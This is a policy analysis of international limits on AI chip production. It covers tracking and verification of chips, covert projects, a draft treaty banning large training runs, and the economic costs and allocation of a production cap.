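Existing chips are harder to account for because nobody registered them when they were made. *Introducing Plan A* argues that most are in data centres too big to hide, and that investigators could trace most of the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The two governments would then move the chips into licensed data centres that each other's auditors could inspect. Public information would not be enough for this search. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* collected public data on more than 500 systems and estimated that they made up only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

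In *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that investigators with access to company records could find 98.5% of existing chips. The stock at the end of 2026 will be about 50 million H100-equivalents, so the missing 1.5% would be 750,000. Dean's forecast of 100 million for the end of 2027, with growth of 2.25-fold a year, implies a similar stock of 44 million at the end of 2026.

The 1.5% could mean very different numbers of chips, because the post first applies it to all existing chips but later imagines China hiding 1.5% of its own. China has about 10% of the world's AI compute, so 1.5% of its chips would be only 75,000. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, cites a colleague's median estimate that a competent Chinese covert project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute.

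The table compares these amounts with a cluster of 100,000 H100s, roughly the size of the largest AI supercomputers in early 2025. The last column gives the time for a training run of 10^26 operations, assuming that the hidden chips are in one place with fast connections and run at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations.

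| Share of chips hidden | H100-equivalents | Number of 100,000-chip clusters | Time for a run of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% of China's | 75,000 | 0.75 | 39 days |
| 0.5% of the world's | 250,000 | 2.5 | 12 days |
| 1.5% of the world's | 750,000 | 7.5 | 4 days |

The largest clusters have grown since then. At a growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, a cluster with 100,000 H100s in early 2025 would have the equivalent of about 500,000 by the end of 2026. Even so, 750,000 missing H100-equivalents would be more than enough for a frontier training run, if somebody could bring them together.

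### What smuggling shows about tracking

Chip smuggling provides some evidence of how many chips might escape. Since 2022, the United States has by default refused to license exports of the most powerful AI chips to China (C4ADS, *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, 2026). CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers still brought about 140,000 AI chips into the country in 2024, though the true number could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Sellers' listings suggested a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but these data are patchy and probably unreliable.

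The median estimate for the total by the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about 4% of the world's stock at the time. The low and high estimates are about 2% and 11%. All three exceed the 1.5% that the AI Futures Project expects investigators to miss.

This doesn't prove the project wrong, because export controls had no registry of serial numbers or location checks to track chips. The Trump administration recommended location checks in July 2025, but TrendForce's *Trump's AI Action Plan Launches* (2025) reported that the details were still unclear. The Chinese government also has no reason to help find smuggled chips now, but it would have one under an agreement.

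However, a Chinese government that intended to cheat could already draw on these smuggled chips. Barnett notes that they may not appear in the sales and financial records that investigators would use to trace other chips. Estimates of their number also vary so widely that if China declared 500,000 smuggled chips, nobody could tell whether that was all of them.

### Searching for secret fabs and data centres

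*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) divides ten ways of detecting violations into three groups: those that need little or no cooperation from the suspected country, those that need access to its facilities, and those that depend on rules for the hardware itself. The search for secret sites relies mostly on methods in the first group, such as satellite images, power data and espionage.

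A fab for advanced chips would be very hard to hide. It takes years to build, uses large amounts of power and purified water, and needs lithography machines that require regular maintenance. ASML knows where it has delivered its extreme ultraviolet machines. Less advanced machines are more widespread, and SMIC uses them to make Huawei's AI chips, so inspectors would also have to visit fabs whose operators claim to make only phone or car chips. Barnett says a new manufacturing method that doesn't need a huge factory is possible, but considers it unlikely soon because new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature.

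Data centres are easier to hide than fabs. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 750,000 H100s would need about 1.1 gigawatts, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. A single site that size would attract attention, but a hundred sites of 11 megawatts each would look much like ordinary industry. Inspectors would therefore do better to follow the chips from the factory than to search for buildings.

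Insiders may be the best source of evidence about a covert project. If 500 people know about one and each has a 0.1% chance per year of revealing it, the chance that at least one of them will is 39% in the first year and 92% over five years. But a government could choose people for their loyalty and punish anyone who talked, which might greatly reduce those odds. Barnett suggests a more reliable sign. Relatively few researchers can advance frontier AI, so other countries might notice if a government recruited many of the best ones and they stopped publishing.

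### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty that relies on finding nearly all the chips. The treaty aims to stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted.

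The ban would apply to models well below today's frontier. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so both would have been illegal. Scher and colleagues chose low thresholds because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because algorithms keep improving, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model over time.

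To enforce the thresholds, intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips through sales records, mandatory reports, power data, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed could perform 10^22 operations in 18 days and 10^24 in five years. But algorithms are improving, and after three more years of sixfold annual gains, the same chips could match the results of a present-day run of 10^24 operations in little more than a week. The treaty would therefore also restrict research that advances frontier AI or weakens the monitoring, and inspectors would interview researchers to check compliance.

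Inspections would be much less intrusive under a production cap than under the institute's treaty. A cap limits how many chips exist and leaves owners free to use them as they like, so inspectors only have to count them. The treaty is concerned less with the number of chips than with what they are doing, so inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to tell whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips will eventually reduce the need for visits. However, the treaty would stop large training runs immediately, while a cap would take years to have much effect.

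### Six ways to check what chips are doing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) gives the most detailed account of how rival governments could monitor chips. It considers rules on projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that companies had described their declared work accurately, that known data centres were doing no undeclared work, and that nobody had hidden chips elsewhere. Baker and colleagues drew on the literature and 18 expert interviews to identify six largely independent "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations without the others.

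| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip runs only approved software and keeps a record of its work | Some versions are common, but rivals can't yet trust them |
| Network taps | Separate devices read the data passing between chips | Engineers could fit some to existing chips, but the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether declared work accounts for all activity | Technical problems remain, and manufacturers would have to make the sensors |
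| Whistleblower programmes | Staff get a safe way to report violations | Ready to use, but effectiveness unknown |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple and familiar, but people can lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Already in use, but hard for other countries to verify |

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified. But they expect that a determined government could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until engineers make substantial progress, and many of these devices don't exist yet. They also warn that verification could expose trade secrets and concentrate power. They suggest monitoring only large projects, and requiring several parties to agree before anyone uses a monitoring device to shut down chips.

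Several of these methods could also show whether a rate limiter still works. An inspector could choose a chip at random, have it sign a message with its secret key to prove its identity, then time it on a standard calculation. A chip held to half speed should take about twice as long as an unrestricted one. An owner might restore the limit only during tests, so inspectors would also need sensors that measured power use continuously. Chips running at full speed would usually draw more electricity.

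### How close the technology is

Engineers made some progress on monitoring in 2026. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimated that devices to monitor traffic between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price, or under $1 million for a $10 billion data centre. Monitoring traffic between chips inside the building is much harder because the chips exchange far more data.

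In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reported that people in the field had mostly agreed on a basic design. The operator declares what its chips are doing, and the other country checks this with added devices and a small separate cluster that can send out very little data. The cluster repeats a random sample of the declared calculations and compares the results. If it repeats one in a thousand, an operator who falsified 1,000 calculations would have a 37% chance of escaping detection, and one who falsified 5,000 would have less than a 1% chance. This works only if each calculation is small, since otherwise an operator could fit a lot of forbidden training into a few of them.

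The design doesn't require either country to trust the other's chips, but it is still at an early stage. In the working draft *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya asks specialists to point out mistakes.

Forecasts of when such systems will be ready vary. *Introducing Plan A* gives one to two years. An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), concludes from deliberately pessimistic assumptions that, with a serious effort, governments could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working alongside company staff could already make unapproved training runs extremely hard to hide. That is plausible for a company that lets inspectors in, but not for a data centre the inspectors don't know about.

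Friedman is much more sceptical in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. According to Plan A's own assessment, core work on physical inspections, reliable reporting and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule. Friedman also rejects the claim that verification can remove the need for trust, because each government would still have to trust the other's initial declaration, the monitoring devices, whoever settled disputes, and the inspectors, who might be spies.

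Nobody has yet made the serious effort the Oxford report calls for. In 2026 IFP, a Washington think tank, was still recommending that the US government set up a consortium with industry to test verification devices and build one fully verifiable data centre. From that starting point, finishing the work in one to two years would be very fast.

A production cap depends much less on this work. Inspectors can count wafers, memory stacks and finished chips with existing methods, without knowing what any chip is calculating. If the monitoring technology arrives late, a cap could start first and rules on use could follow.

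### What a covert project could achieve

The AI Futures Project expects a covert project to have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal, even if a government prepared for it competently. In its best-guess model, such a project has about a 10% chance before 2040 of secretly developing AI that can outperform top human experts. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the agreement, or forces others to abandon it, at around 20%. That figure also includes projects that other countries discover too late.

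A 30-fold shortage of chips may not protect other countries for long. If algorithms improved sixfold a year and the covert project could use all the improvements, it would take about two years to match the effective compute the leaders had before the deal. If it had to discover every improvement itself, with a thirtieth of the research compute but a full-sized staff, it would do research at 22% of the normal speed according to Greenblatt's equation, and catching up would take almost nine years. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that a project with the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

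Secrecy around algorithms is therefore almost as important as tracking chips, but Plan A would require companies to publish their research. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that covert projects could use 38% of all AI progress under this policy, compared with 7% under strict secrecy. Its author still prefers publication because it would give outsiders about 90% of the information they need to judge whether AI is safe, while strict secrecy would give them almost none.

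One commenter in the AI Futures Project's online discussion expects researchers to find, and probably publish, an algorithm that could run superhuman AI on modest hardware. Even a few thousand hidden chips could then be dangerous. Another commenter replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, which fits the results of Gundlach and colleagues. People have tried for decades, without success, to design much more efficient, brain-like AI. But if someone did succeed, counting chips would no longer help governments much in working out who could build dangerous AI.

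Military sites could also undermine the estimates. Governments that expect an agreement may stockpile chips before it starts, and Barnett warns that they may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. The United States and the Soviet Union did accept intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties, despite deep distrust. If a government refused, its rivals could use satellite images, power data and purchase records to estimate what the site contained, but with much less certainty. As a last resort for chips that inspectors could reach but not reliably monitor, Barnett suggests switching them off and letting inspectors from the rival country confirm that they have no power.

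Verification gets harder as the legal stock of chips grows. To be sure that nobody is hiding more than 100,000 H100-equivalents out of 50 million, inspectors have to account for 99.8% of them. After a three-year freeze on production, with a stock of about 150 million, they would have to account for 99.93%. Plan A would allow the United States alone 5 billion in 2032, which would raise the requirement to 99.998%. In a race between countries, 100,000 hidden chips matter less when everyone else has billions, but they could train the same dangerous model however many other chips existed.

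### How governments could lose the ability to verify

*The Closing Window*, published by Barnett in August 2026, examines whether governments could still restrain AI if they decided to do so some years from now. Barnett co-wrote the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty and uses it as the model of restraint, so the paper is not an independent test of that treaty. The paper identifies 15 developments that could make restraint harder. Barnett considers five almost impossible to reverse, six difficult to reverse and four reversible.

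The most direct danger to a hardware limit is that AI chips spread too widely to track. Most are still in large American data centres, but the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly. Collecting chips from thousands of owners would be very difficult. Governments could also lose track of new chips if more countries acquired advanced fabs.

Continued algorithmic progress is one of the five developments that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse. It reduces the compute needed for a given capability, so inspectors have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips. If a single gaming card could eventually train a dangerous model, limits on compute would probably be useless. Better methods for training over many small sites would also make monitoring harder. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious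 traffic, but a skilled adversary might evade both.

Once a dangerous model had been created, inspectors would have to look for anyone with a handful of chips, rather than for large training clusters. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and no one has a way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy.

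Other losses are political and easier to reverse. AI companies may gain enough influence to block restrictions, and governments may refuse inspections or be unwilling to punish violations. Public dependence on AI would be harder to undo, though Barnett would let people keep using existing models.

Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or which model will be the first dangerous one, so Barnett recommends that governments act early. They should find existing stockpiles, require new chips to prove their location in order to work, and keep chipmaking equipment out of countries that are unlikely to accept inspections. They should also fund monitoring technology and require AI companies to report their capabilities, and the United States and China should begin exchanging information.

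This advice is easier to accept than a treaty because most of the measures are cheap and none stops AI development. But without a clear deadline, officials can't show that waiting another year would be too late, and Barnett can't show that there is still time.

Some of the measures would also have drawbacks well before any limit took effect. Barnett suggests restricting small buyers' direct purchases of chips and having them rent computing power instead, so that most chips stay in a few large data centres. Inspectors would find the chips more easily, but universities and small companies would depend on the few cloud providers that owned the chips.

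## Counting the economic costs and who bears them

A hardware limit would cost chipmakers and builders sales and investment, and buyers would pay more for scarce computing power. Companies and governments would have to pay for inspections and paperwork, and everyone would wait longer for the benefits of better AI. These costs can't simply be added up. A higher chip price mostly moves wealth from the buyer to the seller. A fall in a chipmaker's share price partly reflects the profits that investors expect it to lose, so adding that fall to the lost profits would count the same loss twice.

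Compliance is probably the smallest cost. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial verification hardware for Plan A would cost single-digit billions of dollars. Astral Codex Ten guesses, with little evidence, that registration and inspection would raise chip prices by a few per cent. A 3% rise would cost Nvidia's data centre customers about $13 billion a year at the present rate of sales, and even several times that would be small next to the other costs.

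### Lost sales and investment

American companies now spend about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on data centres and the equipment inside them, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026). Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending 25 October 2026. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of it, 110% more than a year earlier. The company expects revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter, according to *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (Xinhua, 2026).

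A freeze on chip production would leave most of these sales in place, while a halt would end most of them. The choice between the two would greatly affect the wider economy, and Furman's work gives a way to estimate that effect.

Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate what would have happened if data centre spending had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, spending was above that trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman estimates that this extra spending raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because he assumes that 75% of it went on imports. The estimate doubles to 0.6% if it includes the extra household spending that results from higher share prices.

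If the extra spending levels off at 1.6% of GDP, which it is on track to reach by the end of 2026, GDP at the end of 2028 will be about 0.45% higher than without the boom. If the spending keeps rising by 0.5% of GDP a year, GDP will be about 0.7% higher. The difference, 0.25% of GDP or about $85 billion a year, is a rough estimate of what a production freeze would cost the United States in lost construction and equipment.

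A halt would be more like the end of the boom. Furman estimates that losing both the investment and the gains in share prices would cut growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, without causing a recession. None of these figures includes productivity gains from AI itself.

Other estimates of the boom's contribution to growth are higher. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, credits AI-related investment with about 1.3 percentage points of recent U.S. growth (EconoTimes, *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*, 2026). Imports may explain much of the gap between estimates, because a dollar spent on a Taiwanese chip adds to American investment but not to American output. The boost may also fade even without limits on chips. Goldman Sachs thinks it is close to its peak (Lichtenberg,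 *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*, 2026).

If chips were limited, some of the money now going into AI would be invested elsewhere. West (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that AI spending is drawing capital away from manufacturing and other productive industries. Consistent with this, Furman's figures show that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Nonresidential construction other than data centres and power projects fell 13% in the past year. High interest rates and tariffs may have caused part of that decline, so a limit on chips might not reverse all of it.

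Other countries would lose more than the United States relative to their size, because the United States imports most of the equipment. Capital Economics, a research firm, expects Taiwan and South Korea to suffer more than the United States if AI investment falls (EconoTimes, *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession*, 2026). The Netherlands is exposed through ASML, which had record quarterly sales of €11.7 billion and a profit of €5 billion (Gore-Langton, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, 2026). ASML had planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027, but under a production cap, chipmakers would need few new machines for AI.

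### What shareholders could lose

In *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), the investor Peter McCluskey estimated how markets would react to a two-year pause starting in 2028. In his central case, the S&P 500 immediately falls 27.8%, or about $20 trillion, and is still down 17.6% a year later.

| Group of companies | Value before the pause | Immediate fall | Fall after a year |
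|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | $8 trillion | 56% | 50% |
| Large cloud companies | $22 trillion | 34% | 24% |
| Frontier AI laboratories | $3 trillion | 69% | 64% |
| AI applications | $4 trillion | 44% | 34% |
| Rest of the S&P 500 | $35 trillion | 12% | 1% |

McCluskey assumes that an international agency slows AI progress fivefold, that spending on training falls 90%, and that the rules after the pause hold progress to half its unrestricted speed. Investors in the model also expect that, without a pause, AI revenue would reach $200 trillion in 2040, more than the world produces today. The index falls between 19% and 36%, depending on how central AI is to growth and how much AI's value depends on new training runs.

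A four-year pause cuts the index by 29.6%, only slightly more than the 27.5% cut from a one-year pause. In the central case, less than 1% of the revenue that AI companies lose by 2040 is lost during the pause itself, and the rest comes from starting later and growing more slowly afterwards. Investors might lose much less if they believed that a limit was temporary and that full speed would return. McCluskey doesn't test a return to full speed, but with progress at 75% of the unrestricted rate, the index still falls 24.5%.

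The model is a poor guide to how a production cap would affect chip prices. A training pause reduces demand for chips, so chipmakers lose sales and have to lower prices, whereas a cap reduces supply, which would raise prices. Chipmakers' shares would probably fall by less than 56% under a cap, although their value also depends on growth that a cap would prevent.

A reader of *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* objected that McCluskey seems to confuse the stock market with the economy, since investors who leave AI put their money into the next best industry. That is fair, but falling share prices also make households spend less. Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, gives a standard estimate that households spend about two cents less for each dollar of share wealth they lose. If Americans owned all the shares, a $20 trillion fall would reduce spending by about $400 billion a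 year, or 1.2% of GDP. The effect has recently been larger than that rule implies, by one estimate that the economist Menzie Chinn cites in EconoTimes' *AI Investment Pullback Could Slow U.S. Consumption Through Falling Stock Values* (2026), in which share wealth accounted for about half of 2025's 2% growth in consumption.

The sharp fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 is little evidence of how investors would react to a limit. An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors were worried about financing, weak returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. Only the last of these resembles a fear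 of limits. Doubts about whether customers will keep buying chips give investors reason to sell Nvidia, while a cap during a shortage might give them reason to hold it.

### How scarcity raises prices

How far a cap would raise prices depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. With an elasticity of 1, a 1% rise in price reduces the quantity that buyers want by about 1%. If the elasticity stays constant,

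capped price = uncapped price × (uncapped quantity ÷ capped quantity)^(1/elasticity)

Suppose manufacturers would sell 83 million H100-equivalents in 2027 at $10,000 each, but governments limit them to 33 million, the figure for 2026. The $10,000 price is a round number for illustration. Each one costs $2,500 to make, so chipmakers earn a gross margin of 75%, about the same as Nvidia's.

| Elasticity of demand | Price per H100-equivalent | Chipmakers' sales | Chipmakers' gross profit |
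|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | $10,000 | $830 billion | $620 billion |
| 2 | $16,000 | $520 billion | $440 billion |
| 1 | $25,000 | $830 billion | $750 billion |
| 0.5 | $63,000 | $2,090 billion | $2,000 billion |

If the price elasticity of demand is 1, chipmakers sell 60% fewer chips but make 20% more profit. Their profits rise whenever the elasticity is below about 1.2. No single company could gain this way by cutting its own output, because its rivals would take its customers, but a cap limits all of them at once, as a cartel would.

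Nobody has measured the elasticity under a cap, but Nvidia's margin is weak evidence of it. A company that can set its own price earns the most profit when its margin equals 1 divided by the elasticity of demand for its products. Nvidia's margin of 74.8% implies an elasticity of about 1.3. Demand for AI chips as a whole should be less elastic than demand for Nvidia's, since buyers can switch from Nvidia to Google or AMD. Chipmakers' profits under a cap might therefore stay about the same or rise. The scenario in the bottom row of the table is unlikely, though, because few buyers could finance $2 trillion of chips in a year.

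The example also treats each year's chips as a separate market, but old chips compete with new ones, so rental prices would rise slowly at first. If the elasticity is 1 and no chips are retired, renting computing power would cost 1.6 times as much after one year of frozen production as it would have without the freeze, and 2.9 times as much after two years.

### Who gains from a cap

Companies that already own chips would collect those higher rents without building anything. The large American cloud companies would gain most, although they would also pay more for new chips. Companies that rent chips, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, would have to pay more or rent fewer.

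If governments gave production rights to existing companies in proportion to past sales, a new chip designer would have trouble entering the market even with a much better chip. Countries with few data centres would pay the higher prices to foreign owners and receive none of the profit.

CNAS reports that Congress approved $30 million through fiscal year 2026 for the National AI Research Resource, which gives American researchers computing power. Private companies are investing about $23,000 in AI for every dollar of that. If computing power cost 2.5 times as much, the programme's budget would buy 40% as much of it.

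Auctioning permits would change who receives the scarcity profit. In the example with an elasticity of 1, a chipmaker that needed $10,000 to cover its costs and usual profit could pay up to $15,000 for a permit. Selling 33 million permits at that price would raise about $500 billion a year and cut chipmakers' gross profit from $750 billion to $250 billion. Buyers would still pay $25,000 per H100-equivalent, because the auction would not increase the supply of chips. But start-ups could bid for permits, and the government could spend the money on people the cap hurts or pay it out as a dividend, as Plan A would.

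An auction works less well with few bidders. Nvidia is so much larger than its rivals that it might win permits cheaply unless governments set a minimum price. The governments that ran the auction would keep the money unless they agreed to share it. A hospital in Kenya, for example, would pay more for computing power whether or not they did.

### The memory shortage

The memory shortage shows how quickly prices can rise when supply is fixed. According to CNAS, some prices for DRAM, the standard working memory in phones and computers, rose more than 600% in 2025, and flash storage prices rose more than 300%. The market research company IDC now expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026 and shipments to fall about 14%, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S.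 Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that prices for data centre inputs and software had risen enough to push up headline inflation.

A cap on AI chip production would probably benefit phone buyers. Memory is in short supply because AI companies keep buying more of it, and the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM. If AI chip production stopped growing, memory makers could use new capacity for phones and laptops, and prices would fall. Buyers of AI computing power would pay more.

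A halt could badly hurt memory makers. AI accounts for most DRAM demand, so the industry would suddenly have far more capacity than it needed, just after investing heavily to expand.

### What a delay in AI's benefits would cost

Forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026). The cost of delay varies just as widely. If AI adds a steady amount to growth, a one-year delay lowers annual output by about one year's worth of that added growth for as long as the boost lasts. For an economy the size of the United States, a 0.1% contribution would make the loss about $34 billion a year, while a 30% contribution would make it almost a quarter of what the country would otherwise have produced.

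The gains so far are near the bottom of that range. Carollo and colleagues find only small effects on productivity, and they think the recent rise in American productivity growth mostly began before generative AI. But they expect large and lasting effects eventually. AI is already speeding up research, and they cite AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. A limit in the next few years might therefore cost little at first and much more later.

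*AI risks are not fundamentally unique* compares an AI pause to pausing electricity in 1880. If AI comes to do most human work, it will drive nearly all growth, so stopping AI would be like stopping technology. The comparison is a stronger argument against a permanent ban than against a limit of a few years that leaves existing models running.

The most forceful argument about delay concerns deaths. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who must decide when to have a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most diseases and reverse ageing. Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if their risk of death stayed as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Launching superintelligence immediately, with a probability x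 of killing everyone, then increases life expectancy compared with never launching it if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97%.

The choice between launching now and launching later is less clear-cut. People have 40 years left to live on average, so each has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying in a given year. Waiting a year is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the chance of surviving the launch by about the same proportion, for example from 80% to 82%. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years and often zero, though a very high starting risk or a preference for benefits that come sooner can lengthen it.

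A three-year freeze might delay AI by 9 to 17 months. If superintelligence could prevent every death, a 9-month delay would result in about 47 million preventable deaths. If it could prevent only a tenth of deaths, the number would be just under 5 million.

Bostrom considers only people alive now. Counting future generations would make extinction far worse and justify much longer delays. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom also objects to deciding for everyone what risk is worth taking. People may not want radical life extension if it came with a 95% chance that AI kills them all, even if, according to a model, they should.

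Bostrom argues that it is often best to move quickly to highly capable AI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully: "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A production cap does the opposite, because it slows progress toward highly capable AI and its effect takes years to build up. A rate limiter that governments could switch on when the pause is needed would fit his argument much better.

### Economic models of delay

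Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, prices a delay in lost services to customers. Gan models the period between AI that can fully automate software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything, which takes 18 months at full speed. The value of the services that customers receive each month is

√(quality of the model × compute used to serve customers)

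In one policy, the company spends 7.5 months using all its compute for safety research, then develops AI at the original pace with more safety research than before. Customers lose 52% of the value of services over two years but only 4.1% over five. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, based on the AI Futures Project's judgements about how dangerous AI is and how much safety research helps. Under a stricter version that works even if safety research is less productive than expected, customers get nothing for the first 30 months and lose 13% of the value of services over five years.

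The five-year losses are small because compute keeps quadrupling every year in Gan's model. At full speed, five years of services are worth almost 14 times as much as two, so early losses barely reduce the five-year total. Under a production cap, customers could not make up the loss in this way. If three years of frozen production left the stock at a ninth of its trend, Gan's formula implies that customers would get a third of the value they otherwise would have, even with equally good models.

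The growth model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates how much risk is acceptable for faster growth, and how much a society should pay to avoid catastrophe. It can't determine the best growth rate, so it gives little guidance on how tight a limit should be.

### What falling costs would preserve

AI on existing chips keeps getting cheaper to use. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Astral Codex Ten puts the yearly fall in the price per token (a short piece of text) at 40-fold. Most of the savings come from smaller models and better methods, and only a small part from better chips.

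Suppose a task costs $1 today and would cost about 8 cents in a year without a cap. If the cap made computing power 2.5 times as expensive as it would otherwise be, the task would cost about 19 cents, still more than 80% less than today. Slower research would reduce the savings somewhat. But a hospital could still use today's best model to read scans at a much lower cost each year, however tight the cap.

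This preserves much of the value of existing AI, including uses that companies have barely begun to adopt. It does less for medicine that depends on much better AI than today's. A specialised model like AlphaFold needs few chips by current standards, so biologists could keep building such tools, but the cures Bostrom hopes for would still come later.

### Compensating the losers

Whether existing chipmakers deserve compensation depends on the type of limit. A freeze at current output might raise their profits, so compensating them would be hard to justify. A halt would cost Nvidia most of its operating income, now about $310 billion a year. The table compares ways of paying, using the earlier example for the auction and the chip purchases.

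| Scheme | Rough cost | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Free permits based on past sales | No public money | Protects Nvidia and gives equipment makers nothing |
| Payments from a permit auction | None, as the auction raises about $500 billion a year | Governments must agree who gets the money |
| Replacing lost profits | About $310 billion a year for Nvidia under a halt, €20 billion for ASML | Companies will claim for growth they expected |
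| Buying the chips above the cap | About $500 billion in 2027, and more each year | Governments end up with a large overhang of ageing chips |
| Buying the chip companies | About $8 trillion | Taxpayers pay for growth that the limit prevents |

McCluskey values the semiconductor industry before a pause at about $8 trillion, roughly a quarter of annual US GDP. By the same model, governments could buy the industry for about $3.5 trillion if they announced the limit first, but its shareholders would have lost the other $4.5 trillion. If the limit is temporary, governments would do better to pay companies to keep their engineers and machines.

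Equipment makers have the best claim to compensation, because a cap would take away orders without raising their prices. They would also be cheap to compensate. Replacing all of ASML's current profit, including profit from machines for other kinds of chips, would take less than a twentieth of the auction revenue in the example.

Countries without chips could receive computing time or a share of the capacity itself. Astral Codex Ten notes that Plan A would give middle powers some compute as a condition of joining. If they received 10% of the 33 million H100-equivalents made each year, their share would be worth about $80 billion a year at the capped price. Every chip they received would be one fewer for American and Chinese companies.

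## Getting governments to agree and to comply

Governments that agreed to freeze chip production would still have to decide how to divide the new chips. The United States has about 72% of the world's AI compute and China about 10%, and the formula they chose could preserve that gap or nearly close it.

The table compares three formulas with a complete halt. It assumes that governments freeze production at 33 million H100-equivalents a year for three years, starting in 2027, when the United States has 36 million and China has 5 million. The figures show each country's stock after three years, in millions of H100-equivalents, without subtracting retired chips.

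| How governments divide new chips | United States | China | Everyone else | American stock compared with China's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By present share | 107 | 15 | 27 | 7 times |
| 40% each to the United States and China | 76 | 45 | 29 | 1.7 times |
| By population | 40 | 22 | 87 | 1.8 times |
| No new chips | 36 | 5 | 9 | 7 times |

Allocating chips by population would improve China's relative position about as much as equal quotas would, but China and the United States would both get far fewer chips because most people live elsewhere. India would receive about as many as China. An equal cap on each country's total stock would be the hardest for the United States to accept. If each country could own 20 million H100-equivalents, American companies would have to switch off 16 million, while China could quadruple its stock.

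The terms each government would accept also depend on what it expects to happen without a deal. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates how much more computing power the United States will have in 2030 than Chinese firms can use, including what those firms rent abroad.

| American policy | If Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
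| Looser, with Chinese firms renting from American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls on sales, smuggling and rentals | 17 times | 5 times |

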